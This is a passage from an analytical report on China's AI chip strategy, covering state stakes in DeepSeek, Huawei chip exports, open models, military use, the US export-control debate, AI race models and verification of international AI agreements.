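| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
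| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

*How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang put the most money into DeepSeek's June round and kept control. There had been speculation that the Big Fund would lead the round, but it took part indirectly through the national AI fund, which gets nearly all its capital from the Big Fund's third phase. The AI fund invested 1 billion yuan, which equals the state's entire 2% share of the round.

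The state's role grew in October. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two financial companies, CICC and Citic Securities, each invested 2–8 billion yuan. SMIC and CXMT also invested undisclosed amounts, and it is unclear whether the 27% includes them.

The 27% is a share of the money raised, not of the company. Investors in the October round hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The state's part of that is

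0.27 × 17.3% = 4.7%.

The AI fund's first investment adds about 0.2%, bringing the known state investors' combined stake in DeepSeek to roughly 5%. China Mobile, one of the largest, owns about 1.3%.

These stakes are too small to control the company through ordinary votes. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes for a merger or a charter change, so a group of shareholders needs at least a third to block one. In the June round, all outside investors except the AI fund had to invest through an entity held by Liang, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The voting terms for the October round are not public, but its investors also hold their shares through a partnership, and the managing partner normally votes for everyone in it.

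The AI fund's voting rights could give it more influence over DeepSeek than its tiny stake suggests. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a seat on its board. No public information shows that the AI fund has a similar right at DeepSeek.

The state can also influence DeepSeek through means other than shares, since it regulates AI services, approves data centres and controls much of the power supply. DeepSeek depends on Huawei for its next large cluster, and SMIC and CXMT supply Huawei. Their investment gives them a reason to want DeepSeek to succeed, and DeepSeek may hope for better access to chips in return. There is no evidence so far that DeepSeek has moved ahead of other customers.

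The clearest benefit is the money. State investors supplied about 29.5 billion yuan over the two rounds. That would buy 118,000 of the 160,000 Huawei cards DeepSeek wants at 250,000 yuan each, excluding servers and buildings. But Tencent, CATL and other private investors supplied most of the capital, and DeepSeek doubled its target for the October round during fundraising, so it could probably have raised a large sum without the state.

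It is also unclear whether state investors have changed DeepSeek's choice of chips. Liang told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and that Huawei might deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Bloomberg's source said DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT. Liang may have been describing a longer-term aim or a separate batch of chips. Both reports appeared before the October round closed, but talks with state investors had probably already begun.

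### Chips and models abroad

Xu Zhijun said in autumn 2026 that, with chips short in China, Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad. Bloomberg reports, however, that the company is trying to export small volumes. If Huawei sold 5% of its estimated 2026 output abroad, foreign customers would get the equivalent of about 44,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 0.2% of what Nvidia will make that year. Such sales could still win Huawei early customers and help it improve its software for foreign users.

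American pressure also discourages buyers. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 of them, then withdrew the statement within about a day.

Open-weight models spread much more easily than chips, since copying a model costs almost nothing and doesn't use up a scarce chip. Models adapted to Huawei's hardware can usually run on Nvidia's too, so foreign users don't need Chinese chips. The programming tools that DeepSeek released in September are also open, so smaller developers can copy some of its solutions for Huawei's chips.

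Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers use or discuss Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Developers in both countries also adopted major open models at similar rates just after release, but adoption kept growing for longer in China. Chinese models hardly appear in US patents, but that may reflect legal caution more than a lack of use, because researchers at American companies mention these models in their papers.

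A downloaded model is of little use without hardware to run it. A model the size of LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 800 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. A user would need at least nine chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, like the smaller version of Huawei's 950DT. At 250,000 yuan each, nine chips would cost about $335,000, not counting the server or the extra memory needed to process users' text. Small companies can rent chips or use smaller models instead. Jin and colleagues found that outside developers often improve on the official versions of open models, and that the gains are largest for small models.

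The benefit of an open model also depends on what its users could have got without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this as

gain from release = usefulness × chance of still lacking a similar model.

In Commey's baseline, a well-resourced adversary, such as a state agency, would take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a restricted model, while scattered defenders, such as open-software maintainers, would take 1.43 years. After one year, the agency would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders would have a 50% chance. Releasing the model would therefore help the defenders more if it is equally useful to both. These waiting times are assumptions, and the result could reverse for a model that needs a lot of hardware, because the agency can probably get chips sooner.

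It is unclear how much of this spread is due to China's chip strategy. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied more open-model code around major American policy moves, including new export controls. The increase was 12 times as large as among American developers, but was only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Both governments had also supported open-source AI before the controls tightened. Chip shortages may give developers another reason to release their models, since a company that cannot serve every customer loses less by letting others run its model on their own hardware.

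### Military users

Patents and tenders are the best public evidence of which chips China's military uses. Reuters reviewed two years of patent applications from the military's National University of Defence Technology and seven universities with close defence ties. It reported in October 2025 that 35 applications cited Nvidia's A100 and 15 cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The A100 dates from 2020, and the United States has barred its export to China since 2022. Patents don't establish which of the chips that researchers had in their laboratories, if any, the armed forces use in the field. They also appear long after the research, so they may not reflect a recent move to Chinese chips.

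Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, studied several hundred military tenders and found that more contractors were promising to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm that they kept this promise. Contractors have a reason to make it because the military worries about foreign equipment.

Military users also benefit from open models, which they can use without a stake in the developer. In early 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Running even a very large model for a small number of users may take only a few dozen chips, so the armed forces could gain a lot from a tiny share of China's supply. They could probably also get that many Nvidia chips from smugglers. Chinese chips therefore help the military mainly because the United States can't easily cut off the supply, and because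 there is less fear that a foreign government has hidden access to them. The number of chips would matter more if the armed forces wanted to train large models of their own.

### Does the policy concentrate capability or spread it?

The policy mostly concentrates the ability to train leading models and serve them to many users. Beijing's limits on Nvidia reduce the total supply of chips, which raises prices and favours wealthy companies. Officials prefer that companies use Nvidia hardware abroad, which is realistic for ByteDance, with its large foreign business, but much less so for a small start-up or a provincial university.

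State favour only partly explains large companies' advantage. Huawei clearly gains from rules that steer customers towards Chinese chips, and state telecoms companies stand to gain from the national network. But ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan, which are private, could outbid smaller rivals in any shortage. American policy also favours large companies, since Washington approved H200 sales to only about ten Chinese buyers. If Beijing let those chips in, the same large companies would get them first, and smaller ones would benefit mainly if the price of renting computing power fell.

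Open models and computing vouchers make AI more widely available, but neither gives small companies the means to compete with the leading developers. A start-up that builds on an open model also depends on the model's developer to keep releasing new versions, and DeepSeek's new shareholders may eventually want more revenue than free models bring in.

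## Does the strategy intensify AI competition between China and the United States?

China's chip strategy probably intensifies competition with the United States, but less directly than the usual account suggests, in which state-backed Chinese chips alarm Washington, it tightens export controls, and Beijing responds by spending more. The controls did not start the drive for self-sufficiency, but they may have sped it up.

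### Testing the loop

If controls led Beijing to spend more, the Big Fund should have grown faster after they began. The table compares the size of each phase with China's GDP in the year it started.

| Phase | Restrictions shortly before it | Size | Share of GDP | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (2014) | Long-standing limits on tools | 138.7 billion yuan | 0.22% | 28 billion over five years |
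| II (2019) | ZTE ban, first limits on Huawei | 204.1 billion yuan | 0.21% | 41 billion over five years |
| III (2024) | Controls on AI chips and tools | 344 billion yuan | 0.25% | 34 billion if paid in over ten years |

Most of the increase in the fund's size matches economic growth. Phase III is about a fifth larger than the earlier phases relative to GDP, but it may spend less per year than Phase II did. The fund's size does not indicate a surge of money after October 2022, though the fund is only one channel of state support and others may have grown faster.

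Demand changed much more. The share of Chinese tools among the equipment in the country's chip factories rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026. The controls gave buyers a reason to switch, and Beijing's purchasing rules later added pressure.

Chinese progress in chips has led Washington to loosen its export controls as well as tighten them. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, according to McGuire. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the change could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

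In November 2026, the United States tightened its rules again to limit Chinese use of American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said in a press release that it wanted to stop companies from renting chips they cannot legally import (BIS (2026)). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

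This rule could increase demand for Chinese chips, although it was not a response to them. Replacing all the computing power that Zakaria thinks Chinese developers rent abroad would take more than Huawei's entire 2026 output, and Huawei has no chips to spare.

Beijing's response has so far been verbal. The foreign ministry accused Washington of coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, but also called for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

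Politicians in both American parties are pressing for further controls. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

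The senators were mainly angry about smuggling and remote access. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. The estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on a mismatch in customs data that also cover ordinary servers. If China could make enough good chips, its companies would have less reason to smuggle foreign ones, and this source of conflict would shrink.

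### American imitation

The United States has adopted some of China's methods. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, about the same share as the first two phases of the Big Fund own in SMIC. But SMIC has other large state shareholders, while Intel's other owners are mostly private.

The US government also arranged to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from H20 and H200 chips in China, so it earns money from sales that its security policy is meant to limit.

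China's subsidies were one argument for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which came almost two years before Phase III of China's chip fund. Each government could justify its spending by pointing to the other's. The U.S. government's stake in Intel is weaker evidence of imitation, because Intel was in financial trouble and President Trump wanted something in return for the grants. But both governments now own shares that gain value when their own chipmakers win customers.

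### Do the controls backfire?

Huang argues that the controls created a protected market for Nvidia's rivals. He told AP that Nvidia was "competing just fine" before them. Without Nvidia, Huawei can charge more, and it gets more revenue and more customers to find faults in its software. The price of its 950PR chip rose by about 20,000 yuan during 2026. That increase would bring in an extra 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) on the 750,000 chips Huawei planned to make, more than Phase III agreed to invest in SMIC South. Some of the increase probably covers higher costs, and Huawei may sell fewer chips than it planned.

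In one of several historical parallels, Britain banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. The water frame, a spinning machine first used in England in 1769, had still reached France by 1779, and Samuel Slater later took the technology to the United States. Britain repealed the last controls on machinery in the 1840s, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*.

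CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* gives more recent examples. American limits on satellite exports drove suppliers out of the business while China sped up its space programme. American software companies lost customers because of limits on encryption until Washington lifted them in 1999. In the early 2000s, officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in processors, which encouraged it to build its own chip industry.

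Export controls on computers in the 1990s failed partly because they used a performance threshold, according to CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*. Buyers could combine many weaker machines, and officials had to keep raising the threshold as ordinary chips improved. Huawei's large systems also combine weaker chips. CEPA accepts that controls make a rival's products more expensive and less capable, but thinks the advantage is too small to justify the damage to American companies.

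The British case is a poor match for today's controls. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out that British customs enforcement was so weak that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for it. Today even many foreign companies obey American rules for fear of penalties. Slater could also remember much of what he needed, while no engineer could rebuild an EUV scanner from memory.

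Cold War export controls may be a better comparison. The United States and its allies coordinated them through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that CoCom's list of restricted goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Even with those technologies, the Soviet computer industry remained far behind that of the United States.

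McGuire disagrees with Huang, arguing that China wanted its own chips anyway, so the controls mainly make them worse and scarcer. He attributes SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond 7 nm to the controls on tools, and expects the best American chips to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 to 17 times as powerful in 2027. American cloud companies were also investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, a gap he attributes mainly to China's lack of chips.

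His evidence on the present gap is strong, but his evidence on how the gap will change is weaker. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the restrictions appear to have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. The restrictions could therefore hold China back for several years but make it stronger later.

Huang and McGuire are partly discussing different controls. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on chipmaking tools or HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Huang's argument is therefore strongest against chip controls, and McGuire's is strongest in favour of tool controls. But tool controls also give Chinese toolmakers new customers, so those controls may also backfire in the long run.

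The dispute over export controls depends partly on when AI matters most. As a hypothetical example, suppose China makes 1 unit of compute a year and could import another 9. Its own output grows by 40% a year with free imports and by 60% without them. Without imports, China has less new compute each year for five years and more from the sixth. If the available imports also grow by 20% a year, the controls hold China back for eight years. Someone who expects decisive advances within five years therefore has more reason to support the controls than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

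### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Some supporters of exports want to sell China chips to keep it dependent on American suppliers. Developers who write code for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, and the revenue pays for American research. Washington could still stop sales in a crisis. According to 凤凰网, Huang has said it would be a danger sign for the United States if DeepSeek released a model first on Huawei's platform.

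But this last advantage undermines the strategy. The more likely Washington seems to cut off sales, the more reason Beijing has to build its own supply, and the sudden stop to H20 sales in 2025 made that threat credible. Selling chips also has an immediate drawback for the United States. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would contain only about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, yet would advance China's computing capacity by two to three years.

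Beijing also has to agree to the sales. In December 2025 McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, but Beijing is publicly known to have let in only about 20,000. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wants to protect its own chipmakers, though it may be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced in November 2026 that the company would stop shipping the H200 to China. The policy may therefore not get another test soon.

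### Evidence that would separate the positions

The table compares what the backfire and slowdown arguments predict.

| Question | If controls backfire | If they mainly slow China | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Chinese toolmakers gain most where controls are strict? | Yes | Not necessarily | Mixed |
| Does Beijing relax its policy when Washington does? | Probably | No | No |
| Does China catch up in AI chip output? | Yes, eventually | No | Not yet |
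| Do Chinese developers stop wanting Nvidia's chips? | Yes, eventually | No | Not yet |

The most promising way to test the argument that controls backfire is to compare types of tools. Controls cover many of the machines that make chips but few of those that package them. In 2025 Chinese companies gained world market share in several fabrication tools and lost it in every major category of packaging and testing equipment. That fits the argument, although Beijing's 50% rule for new chip factories could have had the same effect. Lithography is evidence against it, because China has almost none of the world market despite some of the strictest controls, probably because scanners are so much harder to copy than other tools.

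Beijing did not relax its drive for self-sufficiency when Washington eased its rule on the H200 in January 2026, which is evidence against both Huang's view and the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips. However, one year of looser rules may be too short to restore trust. A better test would be to track whether Chinese developers kept adapting their models to Huawei's chips over several years of stable sales.

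The last two rows support McGuire's view for now. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese companies still order Nvidia's products in large numbers. But the controls could still backfire in the long term. The best early sign of that would be CXMT's HBM yields or Chinese scanners improving faster than they did before the controls.

### How close rivals affect caution

Competition matters for safety because a developer that fears losing may take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

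score = c − s.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower gives up if the second value is at least as large as the first, so the leader can be as safe as

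s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader can afford more caution when its lead is larger or when the rivals fear each other's success less.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Knowing more about a rival can also increase the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 75% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It is 83% if both teams know both, because teams that find they are close in capability take fewer precautions. With five teams it rises to 92%.

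The model offers some support for export controls, because they may preserve the American lead. But if they widen the lead by 20% and also raise enmity by 20%, the leader is no safer. China's strategy may increase the danger both by shrinking the lead and by making Washington more afraid of losing.

The effect on the lead so far seems modest. China now lags the United States by about nine months, according to the rough formula used earlier. Without Chinese-made chips, the lag would be about 11 months, so those chips shorten the American lead by roughly two months. Beijing's limits on imports add back about one month, since letting in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would cut the lag to about eight. If capability grows steadily over time and the leader is not already completely safe, reducing the lead from 11 months to nine would cut the leader's level of safety by almost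 a fifth.

The model only partly fits two states with unequal compute. It treats capability as a matter of chance, whereas governments can change it with subsidies and controls. It also assumes a single race with one winner, but real developers release new AI models every few months and can adjust their precautions. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, which leaves out the possibility that a follower deploys a dangerous system later. An American developer's closest rival is usually another American company, so competition at home may reduce its caution more than competition from Huawei does.

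If compute matters much more than cutting precautions (a high μ in the model), a country far behind in compute gains little by being reckless. Chinese chips would make recklessness more tempting if they brought China close enough for skipped tests to decide the race.

States can also choose not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing and a moratorium. Racing increases speed but reduces safety, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W works much like enmity in the earlier model. When there is little uncertainty about the technology, even a small lead guarantees victory. With more uncertainty, the frontrunner is less sure of winning, so it may have more self-interested reason to accept a moratorium.

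### Agreements to limit or verify AI chips

China's chip factories weaken one incentive to join such an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries whose AI regulation is inspected should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related good under similar controls has six to 59 manufacturers. About two thirds of the compute available to Chinese developers still comes from foreign chips, so access to imports would be some incentive today, but it would be a weaker one if Chinese chips became plentiful and competitive.

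Counting chips would also become harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory because secret data centres may be difficult to find. Export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. Inspectors could trace Nvidia's chips through the records of TSMC and its customers, but they would need access to factories in China to trace Huawei's.

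Outside estimates of the number of Chinese chips are much too rough to verify a treaty. Zakaria's range is so wide that China could hide several clusters the size of the one that trained Meituan's LongCat 2.0.

Meters built into chips could eventually help by recording how much computing each chip does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or until roughly 2031 to 2034 if work had begun in April 2026. Washington could order Nvidia, but not Huawei, to install them. Even if Beijing agreed, American inspectors would worry about back doors added in a Chinese factory, much as Beijing worries about back doors in Nvidia's chips.

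If China consented, verifying an agreement might be no harder than it is now. Inspectors can already visit data centres and count chips, and China's advanced production depends on a few companies, mainly SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. Beijing might also be more willing to sign if it did not fear that a dispute would cut off its chip supply. Domestic factories therefore make it much harder for outsiders to impose an agreement, though they don't necessarily make it harder to negotiate one.

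More Chinese compute would also leave less time to react to cheating on an agreement to pause AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

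Compute also keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a secret project could catch up faster each month. In the main example, both countries have reason to cooperate for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These results depend on assumed costs and benefits, and China is far from having as much compute as the United States. The results suggest that an agreement would be easier to maintain before Chinese chip production catches up.

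### The cost of a conflict over Taiwan

TSMC's factories give both countries a reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. A war or blockade could stop production of nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's 2026 output has more computing power than all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, so losing even one year of production would severely set back American AI.

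If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, China would lose less AI compute than the United States, because export controls already bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. If SMIC's factories kept running, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in output would shrink dramatically. Self-sufficiency could therefore make a conflict less damaging for Beijing, and the American controls have already removed part of what China would have lost.

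But in a war, SMIC might not keep running for long, because it depends on foreign scanners, spare parts and chemicals that the United States and its allies would probably cut off. China's electronics industry also uses many ordinary chips from Taiwan. Beijing would have to consider military failure, lost trade and financial sanctions too, any of which could matter more than chips.

New TSMC factories in Arizona would similarly reduce the damage a war would do to the United States, which could make Washington either less willing to defend Taiwan or less afraid of a long conflict. The most dangerous period may be when China can supply its own chips but the United States still depends on Taiwan. China is not close to self-sufficiency in AI chips.
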